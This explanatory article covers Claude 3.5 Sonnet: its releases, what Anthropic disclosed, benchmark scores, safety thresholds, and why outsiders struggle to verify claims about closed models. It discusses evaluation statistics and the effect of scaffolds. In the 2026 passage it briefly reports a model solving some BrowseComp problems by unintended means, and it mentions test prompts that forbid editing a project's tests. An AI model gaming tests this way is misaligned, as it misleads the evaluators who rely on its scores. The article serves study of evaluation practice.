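# Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the problem of judging closed AI models from outside

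## What Claude 3.5 Sonnet was and what the public could learn about it

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a large language model, a program that takes in the conversation so far and computes what should come next, one short piece of text (a token) at a time. The San Francisco company Anthropic released it on June 20, 2024, upgraded it under the same name on October 22, 2024, and retired it from its own service on October 28, 2025. In Anthropic's own tests, it was among the strongest models on sale at both releases, especially at programming. Newer models have long since overtaken it. It remains a useful case because many people outside Anthropic used it, tested it and argued about its limits, but hardly any of them could look inside it.

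### Release, upgrade and retirement

Anthropic sells its models in tiers. In the Claude 3 family of March 2024, Haiku was the cheap and fast model, Opus was the large and expensive one, and Sonnet was in between. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost the same as Claude 3 Sonnet but ran twice as fast as Claude 3 Opus and beat Opus on the tests that Anthropic reported. Anthropic recommended it for customer support, for multi-step tasks, for updating old software, and for reading charts and hard-to-read images in retail, logistics and finance. Anyone could use it for free on Claude.ai, and businesses could build it into their products through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon and Google.

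The October upgrade improved coding most. It also added "computer use", in which a developer's software sends the model screenshots and the model responds with mouse movements, clicks and typing. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described this function as experimental and error-prone, and said the model still had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. Early customers included Replit, which used the upgrade to check apps while its programming agent was still building them.

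The upgrade kept the same price, speed and name. The unchanged name caused some confusion, and users began calling the upgrade "Claude 3.6". According to the programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), Anthropic skipped that number for its next release because users were already using it. The company later used the nickname too, referring to "Claude Sonnet 3.6" in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025).

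"Claude 3.5 Sonnet" therefore names two models. Programmers told them apart by their full identifiers, claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 and claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. Each identifier refers to a snapshot, a fixed version of a model. Anyone who reads a test result for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" needs to know which snapshot the testers ran, because Anthropic's figures for the two differ by more than fifteen percentage points on one programming test.

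Most of what the public knows about how people used the October snapshot comes from Anthropic. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) analysed Claude.ai conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 with a tool that has Claude sort conversations into categories and gives the researchers only totals. Users of the October snapshot brought it more software development and debugging than users of Claude 3 Opus did, while Opus users brought more creative writing and more work on teaching materials. This comparison does not show what share of the snapshot's work was code. The data also leave out business customers and everyone who reached the model through their own software. Anthropic chose which totals to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the count because the conversations are private.

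Anthropic announced the retirement of both snapshots on August 13, 2025. Its *Release Notes* for that day gave the retirement date as October 22, but its running record, *Model deprecations*, lists October 28. Requests to the model fail after retirement, though Amazon and Google set their own dates for the versions they operate. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access for comparative studies among the downsides of retirement. One week after the model went offline, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so only Anthropic can bring Claude 3.5 Sonnet back.

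### Weights, and who holds them

The weights of a model are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. A developer sets them through training, in which the model predicts pieces of text from a vast collection called the training data. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Further training, partly on human judgements of the model's answers, then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model on their own machines, study it, change it and keep it permanently.

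Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a closed model, meaning that Anthropic never published its weights. Other people's programs used it through an API, an interface that let them send text to the model on the company's computers and receive its replies. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024.

Publishing a model's weights does not reveal everything about how it was trained. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* about DeepSeek's claim to have trained its model for about $6 million. Anyone with the weights can verify the model's size, but they can't determine from the weights how much text DeepSeek used in training, and the cost depends on both. The training data of an open-weight model may be as private as Anthropic's.

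### Kinds of access

A tester can have more access to a model than a customer with an API key but less than an engineer at Anthropic. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses terms adapted from software testing to describe the different kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can only choose inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also see the model's weights and internal computations and change them, for instance by fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training on chosen examples. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The paper adds a further category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, records of method and the results of internal tests.

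The public had black-box access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus the few documents that Anthropic chose to publish. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself, while documents only describe it. A customer can, for example, send the model a thousand questions and see how it answers them.

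Anthropic's product is more than the model, and Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box tester cannot study a system's parts separately. According to *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's main technical description of the family (its "model card"), when automated systems flagged a prompt as breaking the usage rules, the model received an additional instruction to respond more cautiously. A tester who received a guarded or unhelpful answer could not be sure whether it came from the weights alone or partly from the hidden instruction.

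### What Anthropic disclosed and what it withheld

Most of the official information on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is in two launch announcements and two short supplements to the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (June 2024) and *Model Card Addendum* (October 2024). The table compares what Anthropic published with what a customer could do to check it.

| Subject | What Anthropic published | What a customer could do |
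|---|---|---|
| Price | $3 per million tokens of input, $15 per million of output | Read the bill |
| Context length (how much text the model can take in at once) | 200,000 tokens, or roughly 500 pages | Send a text of that length |
| Knowledge cutoff (the date at which its knowledge of the world ends) | April 2024, for both snapshots | Ask about dated events, for a rough answer |
| Test scores | Results on public tests and on an internal coding test | Rerun the public tests |
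| Safety classification | ASL-2, for both snapshots | Run similar tests, without Anthropic's thresholds or methods |
| Training data | A general description of the data for the Claude 3 family | Look for indirect signs |
| Size and architecture | No figure or design; in 2025, the word "mid-sized" | Guess from price and speed |
| Training compute | No figure; a statement that it lay below an internal threshold | Estimate it indirectly |

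Anthropic classed Claude 3.5 Sonnet as ASL-2, a level it described as indicating no risk of catastrophic harm. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a grade in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on how much protection a model requires. In June, Anthropic tested whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit security flaws, or write software on its own. It set a "threshold of concern" for each area beforehand and reported that the model had exceeded none of them. The addendum contains neither the thresholds nor the model's scores against them, so readers cannot tell how close the model came.

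The Claude 3 model card lists broad sources of training data: public internet text, non-public data from third parties, material from paid contractors, and data that Anthropic generated itself. According to the card, the training data excludes customers' conversations. An outsider could not determine from these descriptions whether the data included a particular book, website or test question.

Even less information is available about compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. The June addendum places the model below "the 4x effective compute threshold" at which Anthropic would have had to run its full set of safety tests. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods, so the statement limits how big a step the model was without giving the size of that step. Outside researchers recorded the weights, data and code as closed, and the development cost and compute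 as unknown, in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents.

Amodei disclosed some of this missing information in January 2025, while rebutting the idea that DeepSeek had matched American models at a tiny fraction of their cost. He described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a mid-sized model that had cost "a few $10M's to train". He declined to give the exact number and denied a rumour that Anthropic had used a larger or more expensive model in its training. Willison remarked that he had not seen these details anywhere before. Amodei dated the training to nine to twelve months earlier, roughly the first four months of 2024, which fits the April knowledge cutoff. The match is only mildly reassuring because both dates come from Anthropic.

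### Capability, elicitation and bounds

A test directly measures only what a model did on that occasion, not what it usually does or what it can do, which are also different from each other. Even a tester with unlimited time at the API would face this difficulty, which is unrelated to secrecy.

An older Anthropic model shows the difference. In November 2023 Gregory Kamradt tested Claude 2.1 by hiding a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco (eat a sandwich in Dolores Park) in a very long document made up of essays on startups, then asking the model what the most fun thing to do in San Francisco was. The model often replied that the essays did not answer the question. It scored 27% when Anthropic ran the test. According to Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, the score rose to 98% when the company started the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant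 sentence in the context:" and let the model continue. The weights were the same in both runs, and the added words contained nothing about San Francisco. Anthropic's explanation was that training against unsupported claims had made the model reluctant to rely on a sentence that looked out of place. Whatever the cause, the model was able to find the sentence, but someone who had seen only the 27% score might well have concluded that it could not.

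*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a formal definition of capability that helps to locate the problem. Take a model M, a range of questions Q, a range of ways of asking P, and a score m for each answer. The model has the capability if its average score stays clearly above some baseline τ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \ge \tau,$$

and if small changes of wording do not upset the result. Much depends on P. With plain questions only, Claude 2.1 averages 27%; with the extra sentence in every prompt, 98%. The paper deals with such cases by calling a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal computations while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if only training would supply it. A customer at an API can prompt but cannot steer. If a hundred prompts fail, the customer still does not know whether the capability is latent or absent.

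Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. It covers prompts, tools, the surrounding software that lets a model work in many steps (a scaffold), fine-tuning, and the computing budget for each attempt. Whether fine-tuning belongs on that list is disputed. Under the definition just given, a skill that appears only after training was absent before, but Casper and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as a way to uncover dormant harmful capabilities. Including fine-tuning makes more sense when the concern is what somebody could eventually get a model to do.

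Developers can also draw out a model's abilities in ways their customers can't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure on a test of dangerous knowledge. Anthropic used internal techniques to get answers without refusals, but conceded that a version without safety training might still do better.

Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. When a model completes a task, it sets a lower bound on its capability, meaning that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats such a demonstration as conclusive, which is right as long as the model did the task and did not, say, recall a published answer. An upper bound, a level that the model has been shown not to exceed, is much harder to establish. A claim that a model cannot do something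 is "only as good as the effort spent asking" (*What Lies Beyond Perception*, 2026), since a better prompt or scaffold might have turned failure into success.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments of AI still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. It argues that such material rarely reveals the precise conditions of a company's test, whether the conclusions apply in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Several of its authors work for organisations that test or audit AI systems and would gain from deeper access, but the thresholds missing from the June addendum are a fair example of the problem. How an outsider can check a claim about a closed model depends on the kind of claim. One well-documented success may be enough to show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do something.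 Showing that it could not requires an account of how hard somebody tried, and a claim about its size or training data may be impossible to check by questioning the model, however many questions are asked.

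## Anthropic's own test results

Anthropic published its evidence of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do in two documents, an eight-page addendum to the Claude 3 model card in June 2024 and a fourteen-page one in October. Outsiders could check some of the claims with a few API calls but had no way to check others, sometimes on the same page.

### Scores on public tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Four public benchmarks give a fair picture of the two snapshots. The figures come from Anthropic's October addendum, which reports the company's first tests of the June snapshot on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

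| Benchmark | What the model must do | June snapshot | October snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions that are hard to solve with a web search | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| HumanEval | Write a short Python function that fits a description | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Solve problems from a US mathematics competition for strong high-school students | 9.6% | 16.0% |
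| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported problem in a real Python project | 33.4% | 49.0% |

SWE-bench Verified is the test closest to paid work. The model receives a problem report, such as a description of a crash, from an open-source project's public records. It writes a script that reproduces the crash, searches and edits the project's code, and reruns the script, continuing until it decides it has finished. A grading program then runs tests that came with the real fix and were hidden from the model. Anthropic reported pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@k is the share solved in at least one of k attempts). The October score of 49.0% beat the 45.2% then at the top of the public leaderboard.

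Anthropic printed margins of error for only one benchmark in the two addenda, a test of computer use called OSWorld. Readers can estimate the others. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average score, and for a model that solves a share p of n tasks it is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so each snapshot's score has a standard error of a little over two points, and luck cannot explain a gain of 15.6. HumanEval has 164 tasks and a standard error of about two points, which is larger than the 1.7-point gain. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and a standard error of about three and a half points on each score, so the 5.6-point gain is likely but not certain to reflect real improvement. Comparing the snapshots question by question would be more precise because both faced the same questions, but the addenda contain only totals, not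 individual answers. The AIME gain looks large as a ratio but amounts to about two more problems out of thirty.

The scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. The June snapshot scored 59.4% on GPQA Diamond with a single answer and no worked examples in the prompt, and 67.2% when Anthropic gave it five worked examples and took the most common of 32 answers. The October snapshot's AIME score rose from 16.0% to 27.6% when Anthropic took the most common of 64 answers. Anthropic labelled these settings clearly, but people who quote the scores tend to leave them out.

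### A private coding test beside a public one

In June, Anthropic had no SWE-bench score. Its evidence on agentic coding, in which the model works through many steps with tools, came from a test it had built itself. Each problem was based on a real change to an open-source project. The model got a plain-language description of a bug fix or new feature, then had to find and edit the right files, typically three or four and sometimes as many as twenty. It could run its code and correct its mistakes, but it had no internet access and could not see the tests that determined whether it passed.

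That is very close to a description of SWE-bench, and by October Anthropic had run five of its models on both.

| Model | Internal coding test | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October snapshot | 78% | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June snapshot | 64% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38% | 22.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17% | 7.2% |

The two tests rank the models in the same order, which is decent evidence that the internal test tracked real progress, but their scores differ widely. A software firm that saw only the internal results would expect the October snapshot to handle nearly four in five fixes, while the public results suggest slightly fewer than half. In June, only the internal results were available. Four months later, the June snapshot scored about half as much on the public test as it had on the internal one.

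Anthropic did not explain the gap. The internal problems may have been easier, or their descriptions clearer than the reports users file on real projects. The addenda do not include the number of problems in the test, the projects they came from or how Anthropic chose them, so an outsider cannot decide between these explanations or calculate a standard error. A score of 64% would have a standard error of almost seven percentage points with 50 problems and about two with 500.

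SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure the model's true ability either. Its problems and their fixes were already public, so a model may have been trained on them, and Anthropic believed that a better scaffold and better prompts would have raised the 49% score. Scores like this depend on the problems as much as on the model, but other people can at least inspect the problems in the public test.

### How far outsiders could check each claim

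The public scores were the easiest to verify because anyone with an API key could put the same questions to the same snapshot while the model was available. Testers were unlikely to match a score exactly, and had to work out whether the prompt, the scaffold or chance explained the difference. But thousands of programmers had reason to check, so they would quickly have discovered a large exaggeration.

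Anthropic's comparisons by human raters were harder to repeat. The company asked people to chat with its models on set kinds of task and recorded how often they preferred the new model to an older one, with 50% meaning a tie. Anthropic reported that the June snapshot beat Claude 3 Opus in 82% of comparisons in law, 73% in finance and 60% in coding. An outsider could hire raters and run a similar comparison but couldn't repeat Anthropic's exactly, because neither addendum gives the number of raters or the questions they asked.

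Even so, the win rates are a reason to be cautious about the benchmark scores. Raters preferred the October snapshot to the June one in only 52% of coding comparisons, although its SWE-bench score was almost one and a half times as high. Plausibly, the upgrade helped most with long tasks in which the model uses tools, and people who asked for code in a chat window hardly noticed it.

For the internal coding test, an outsider could do no more than compare its results with those of similar public tests, as above.

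The June claim about effective compute was further out of reach. It amounts to an inequality,

$$C_{\text{new}} \times A_{\text{new}} < 4 \times C_{\text{old}} \times A_{\text{old}},$$

where C is the amount of calculation used in training and A is the efficiency with which the training methods turn calculation into capability. The "old" model was presumably Claude 3 Opus, on which Anthropic had last run its full set of safety tests. The addendum has no definition of the term and no value for any of the four quantities. A good outside estimate of the two C's would not settle the matter, because A depends on training methods that Anthropic keeps private and on how the company chooses to measure them. Yet the claim had consequences, since it excused the June model from the full tests, and Anthropic wrote in October that the upgrade had not triggered them either. In both cases the company ran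 a range of safety tests anyway.

Anthropic did not publish its safety thresholds, so nobody outside the company could check them. If the June model had crossed one, Anthropic planned to convene a council of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the leaders of its testing teams and outside experts to decide whether to test further or add protections. The procedure is sensible, and fixing the thresholds in advance guards against moving them later, but readers had to take Anthropic's word that it had worked. In October, Anthropic reported stronger capabilities in all three areas of concern, again without figures, and concluded that the model did not need stricter safeguards.

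Anthropic (2026) later stated in its Transparency Hub, a public collection of model summaries, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet crossed no new thresholds for autonomous work "beyond those already reached" by the October snapshot. This wording implies that the October snapshot had reached at least one threshold. The October addendum mentions none, but the two statements would be consistent if that threshold was lower than the one for stricter safeguards.

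### The choice of rivals

Anthropic compared the June snapshot with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and an early version of Meta's Llama 3 400B. It took most of the rivals' scores from their developers' publications, so the test conditions were not always the same, and it left a blank where it had no score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Claude was given no worked examples, Llama eight and Gemini eleven. Worked examples usually help, so this difference probably favoured Llama and Gemini.

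Another mismatch favoured Claude. Anthropic said the model set a new standard on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Claude's best score was 90.4%, with five worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The table gives a GPT-4o score only for the setting without examples, where GPT-4o led by 88.7% to 88.3%. All the figures are in the table, but readers have to check it row by row to see that the claim depends on the setting.

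The addendum's tables for SWE-bench Verified, the internal coding test and the raters' preferences include only Claude models. Its only outside comparison for the upgrade's most important result is a footnote giving the leaderboard's 45.2%.

The most disputable omission was o1, a family of models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024 and that reason at length before they answer. Anthropic excluded them from its October tables because, it said, they "depend on extensive pre-response computation time", which made comparison difficult and put it outside the document's scope. This reasoning has some merit. A customer who needs a reply in two seconds is not choosing between the two kinds of model, and a table that ignores how much computation each answer takes can mislead.

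But Anthropic did not apply the principle evenly. The AIME results in the same table include the score for the most common of 64 answers, a method that also uses much more computation to improve accuracy. The GPT-4o figures beside them came from OpenAI's announcement of o1, which showed o1 doing far better than GPT-4o on AIME. And Anthropic's launch announcement for the upgrade did compare the upgraded model with o1-preview, the version of o1 then available, on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude scored higher.

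Anthropic's table shows the October snapshot leading GPT-4o on AIME by 16.0% to 9.3%, but it omits o1, which was also on sale and much better at competition mathematics. Anthropic claimed the lead only "among its model class", so the statement was accurate. Buyers would have learned more from a table that included o1, with a note about its computing time.

### Reasons for trust and for doubt

Unlike its customers, Anthropic could test unreleased versions of the model, run as many attempts as its computers allowed, and measure how much safety training lowered the results. Overstating those results could have damaged its reputation, because customers could rerun the public benchmarks and would notice if the model scored well below the published figures.

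The addenda include some results unfavorable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o beat the June snapshot by 76.6% to 71.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the October one by 86.5% to 78.3%. The October snapshot was also slightly less accurate than the June one at reading documents. It refused 89.2% of a set of toxic prompts, down from 96.4%, although it wrongly refused fewer of the harmless prompts from the same collection. Anthropic reported these declines in its tables but did not discuss them in the text.

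Better evidence comes from later models, for which Anthropic has compared its own results with public ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical work at a computer's command line. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 52.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 42.0%, and the public leaderboard had them at 51.8% and 44.5%. The differences are within the noise, and Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 was lower than the public one. The company has also revised scores downwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrects the model's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 74.72% to 74.01%, after an improved check found nine more problems that the model had solved by unintended means.

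A developer's test results can mislead even when every number is accurate. Anthropic decides which tests to report, in which settings and against which rivals, and it publishes the results when it is trying to sell the model. It gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Mythos 5.1's scores on 212 benchmarks, while the capabilities chapter of that model's public card covers a few dozen. Anthropic may have good reasons to leave out the rest, such as duplication or poor quality, but readers cannot tell whether the published tests are typical. Nobody has published a comparable count for 2024, when the addenda were far shorter.

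Private methods can also change a score on a public test. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a theoretical physics benchmark, and reported results on its own corrected version. The corrections may well make the test fairer, but they make the score harder to compare with anyone else's. Individual scores on public tests still deserve a good deal of trust, but the general impression a launch document leaves deserves less, because customers cannot reproduce the selection of results behind it.

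### What Anthropic reports in 2026

The closest 2026 counterpart to the addenda is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a document of about 145 pages published on June 30. Sonnet 5 averaged 85.2% on SWE-bench Verified over five trials, compared with 49.0% for the October 2024 snapshot. Anthropic has dropped AIME because models now score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. It instead used the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs and took place after Anthropic had collected almost all of the model's main training data. Sonnet 5 scored 79.5% on the Olympiad.

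Anthropic now states the number of trials for most tests, the limit on the model's output, and how it tried to keep the model from finding answers online. In its standard setting, the model reasons at maximum effort before it answers, so such reasoning, which kept o1 out of the 2024 tables, no longer separates Claude from its competitors. Most scores for rival models still come from their developers or from leaderboards.

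Some of the new details are admissions. Anthropic could not reproduce the scores that the company Surge AI had published for its own benchmark of professional documents, and Anthropic's results were lower. It had also been underreporting an earlier model's computer-use score because of a faulty tool and a tight limit on output. Customers cannot reproduce one of its results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, because some problems take longer than the hour that the public API allows. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic gives standard errors for some tests and concedes that one set of mathematics problems may overlap with the training data, since it had not checked for overlap.

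The claims that were hardest to check in 2024 are still hard to check, though Anthropic now explains more of its reasoning. The Mythos 5.1 card describes CoBench, a private test in which a model gets an old copy of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages and must find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic states that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The 2024 addenda gave no such threshold. But outsiders cannot run CoBench because its material is confidential, and Anthropic removed many of its other measures of how fast AI is speeding up its research from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. The card does include several pages of findings from METR, in METR's own words.

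These reports still use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a reference point. Anthropic combines many test results into a single capability index, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI, and sets its scale by giving the June 2024 snapshot a score of 130. Mythos 5.1 scores about 162 and Claude Opus 5.5, in Anthropic's later summary, about 169. Because the index uses internal results, its values do not match Epoch AI's public ones and outsiders cannot recompute it. They also cannot run the June 2024 snapshot.

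Anthropic released two newer models on November 9, 2026, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He wrote that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement, so its decisions about risk categories are ultimately "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz agreed that the new model had not crossed the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for biological weapons, but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

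## Benchmarks and rankings run by outsiders

Honest testers who reran public benchmarks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet got scores that differed from Anthropic's and from one another's, sometimes by ten percentage points. Interpreting such a gap requires knowing how the testers set up their runs and how much of the gap could be due to chance.

### Rerunning a test through an API

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, is one of the simplest benchmarks. The tester writes a program that puts each question into a prompt, sends it to the API with the full identifier of a model snapshot, finds the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key.

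Even here the tester must decide whether to tell the model to think step by step, whether to put a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) before the question, and what temperature to use. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely ones more often. In an article on why scores disagree, Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, two of them from OpenAI. The prompt wording differed in all four, and the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1.

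Grading also differs. Epoch AI gives no credit unless the reply states its answer in a fixed format, and under that rule the model Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing. It scored so low because it failed to write "Answer:" and a letter where the program looked for them, not because it lacked knowledge of science.

Epoch ran the October snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of three points. Anthropic had reported 65%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Most of Epoch's standard error comes from which questions happened to be in the test, and Anthropic used the same 198. The model's answers also vary between runs, but even if Anthropic ran the test only once and every answer was a coin toss, the worst case, this would produce a standard error of only about three and a half points. Epoch attributed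 the gap to different settings but could not say which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

Comparing scores from different sources can mislead readers. Anthropic's figure for the older June snapshot was 59.4%, so a reader who set it beside Epoch's 55% for October would conclude that the upgrade had made the model worse at science. Gaps this large seem to be unusual. When Epoch AI later compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own, Google's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 86.4% against Epoch's 84.8%, and Mistral's figure for Mistral Large was 48.6%, lower than Epoch's 51.3%.

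### The scaffold behind the 49%

On tests of multi-step work, the scaffold affects results more than the wording of a question does. Anthropic published the scaffold it used to score 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so outsiders could copy it. It consists of a tool for running commands, a tool for viewing and editing files, and a prompt that suggests how to approach a fix. A run can continue until the model fills its context.

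Anthropic kept this design simple but spent a lot of effort on the tools. Models sometimes gave the wrong file path after moving to another folder, so Anthropic made the edit tool require full paths. To edit a file, the model provides the old text and its replacement, and the edit works only if the old text occurs exactly once. An outsider testing the same model with cruder tools would have measured weaker programming ability.

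Anthropic found that some correct solutions in its run failed because of a faulty set-up or because they did not match the hidden tests. It had also given the model no way to open image files, which made problems in the plotting library Matplotlib harder to debug. Instructions can also affect grading. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a prompt that forbids the model to change the project's tests, because the grader runs the original tests and would fail a model that sensibly reorganised the code and adjusted the tests to match.

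A week after the upgrade's launch, the team behind OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, submitted a score of 53.0% with the same snapshot. A blog post, *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), compared the two entries and found that OpenHands had reused Anthropic's edit tool and nearly all of its prompt. The differences it found were an extra system message and a different description of the command tool. The OpenHands prompt contained an error that sent the model to a nonexistent folder.

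Yet the two entries solved noticeably different problems:

| | Anthropic's scaffold succeeded | Anthropic's scaffold failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands succeeded | 205 | 60 |
| OpenHands failed | 40 | 195 |

Part of this is randomness. Xingyao Wang of the OpenHands team replied to the post that the same code, run on the same problems at temperature zero, typically gives different results every time. The snapshot solved 305 of the 500 problems, or 61%, in at least one of the two runs, which is a better indication of what it could do than either score alone.

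Newer models' scores also depend on the scaffold. According to Epoch AI's article, switching scaffolds changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Computing resources affect scores too. When Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different resource limits, with the same scaffold and tasks, success rates rose as the limits loosened. Under the strictest limit, a brief jump in memory use can stop a program that would otherwise have finished, and the grader records a failure.

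Outsiders also depend on whoever hosts the model. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models through different hosts and found that each model's score varied by host, partly because some hosts cut replies short or returned errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only a few official hosts, which limited this problem, but an overloaded server could still lower its score.

### How much a lead is worth

Anthropic presented its 49.0% as beating the previous best of 45.2%. Each of these scores comes from 500 problems and has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

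$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2} \approx \sqrt{2.24^2 + 2.23^2} \approx 3.2.$$

The lead of 3.8 points is therefore about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much in more than a fifth of such comparisons. The new record was not a statistically significant improvement by the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

The formula comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing. Evan Miller worked at Anthropic, and the paper came out two weeks after the upgrade. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imagined pool, and the standard error describes how far the score might move with another draw. Someone who cares only about these 500 problems can ignore that part of the uncertainty, but almost everyone reads the score as a measure of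 general programming skill.

A comparison can be much sharper if the testers publish their results problem by problem. Some problems are hard for every system, and an unlucky draw of hard problems lowers both scores together. Taking the difference on each problem removes this shared luck. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired comparison as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)},$$

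where the last factor is the correlation between the two systems' scores across problems.

Accounting for the correlation between the two systems' results makes the OpenHands comparison more precise. OpenHands led Anthropic's scaffold by four points, which is only 1.3 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. But the counts in the table imply a correlation of about 0.6, which cuts the standard error from 3.2 points to 2.0, so the lead is two standard errors. The calculation depends on the 100 problems that only one system solved, of which OpenHands solved 60. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. OpenHands probably had the better scaffold, but the evidence is not strong.

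Doing the same for the 45.2% record would require that system's results on each problem. If those results also had a correlation of 0.6 with Anthropic's run, the lead would be about 1.9 standard errors instead of 1.2. The actual correlation could be higher or lower.

These calculations may still understate the uncertainty, because they treat each problem as independent. Many problems in SWE-bench Verified come from the same software projects, and a model that understands one project well may solve many of its problems. Miller recommends calculating the standard error over groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical testing pipelines are 40 to 60%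 too small.

Testers can reduce the noise in the model's answers by asking each question several times. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the random choice of questions still adds variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that paired comparisons with averaged answers can detect differences several times smaller than the ordinary method can. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, Miller also suggests using the probability the model assigns to the correct letter instead of repeating the question. Outsiders could not do this with Claude because Anthropic's API did not return those probabilities.

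### Whether the model tested is the model named

All of this assumes that the API serves the model it names. Customers started to worry about this in 2023, when many ChatGPT users felt that it was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They gave each snapshot 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and told it to think step by step about whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June snapshot did not follow the instruction to reason and only answered yes or no. The accuracy of the cheaper GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

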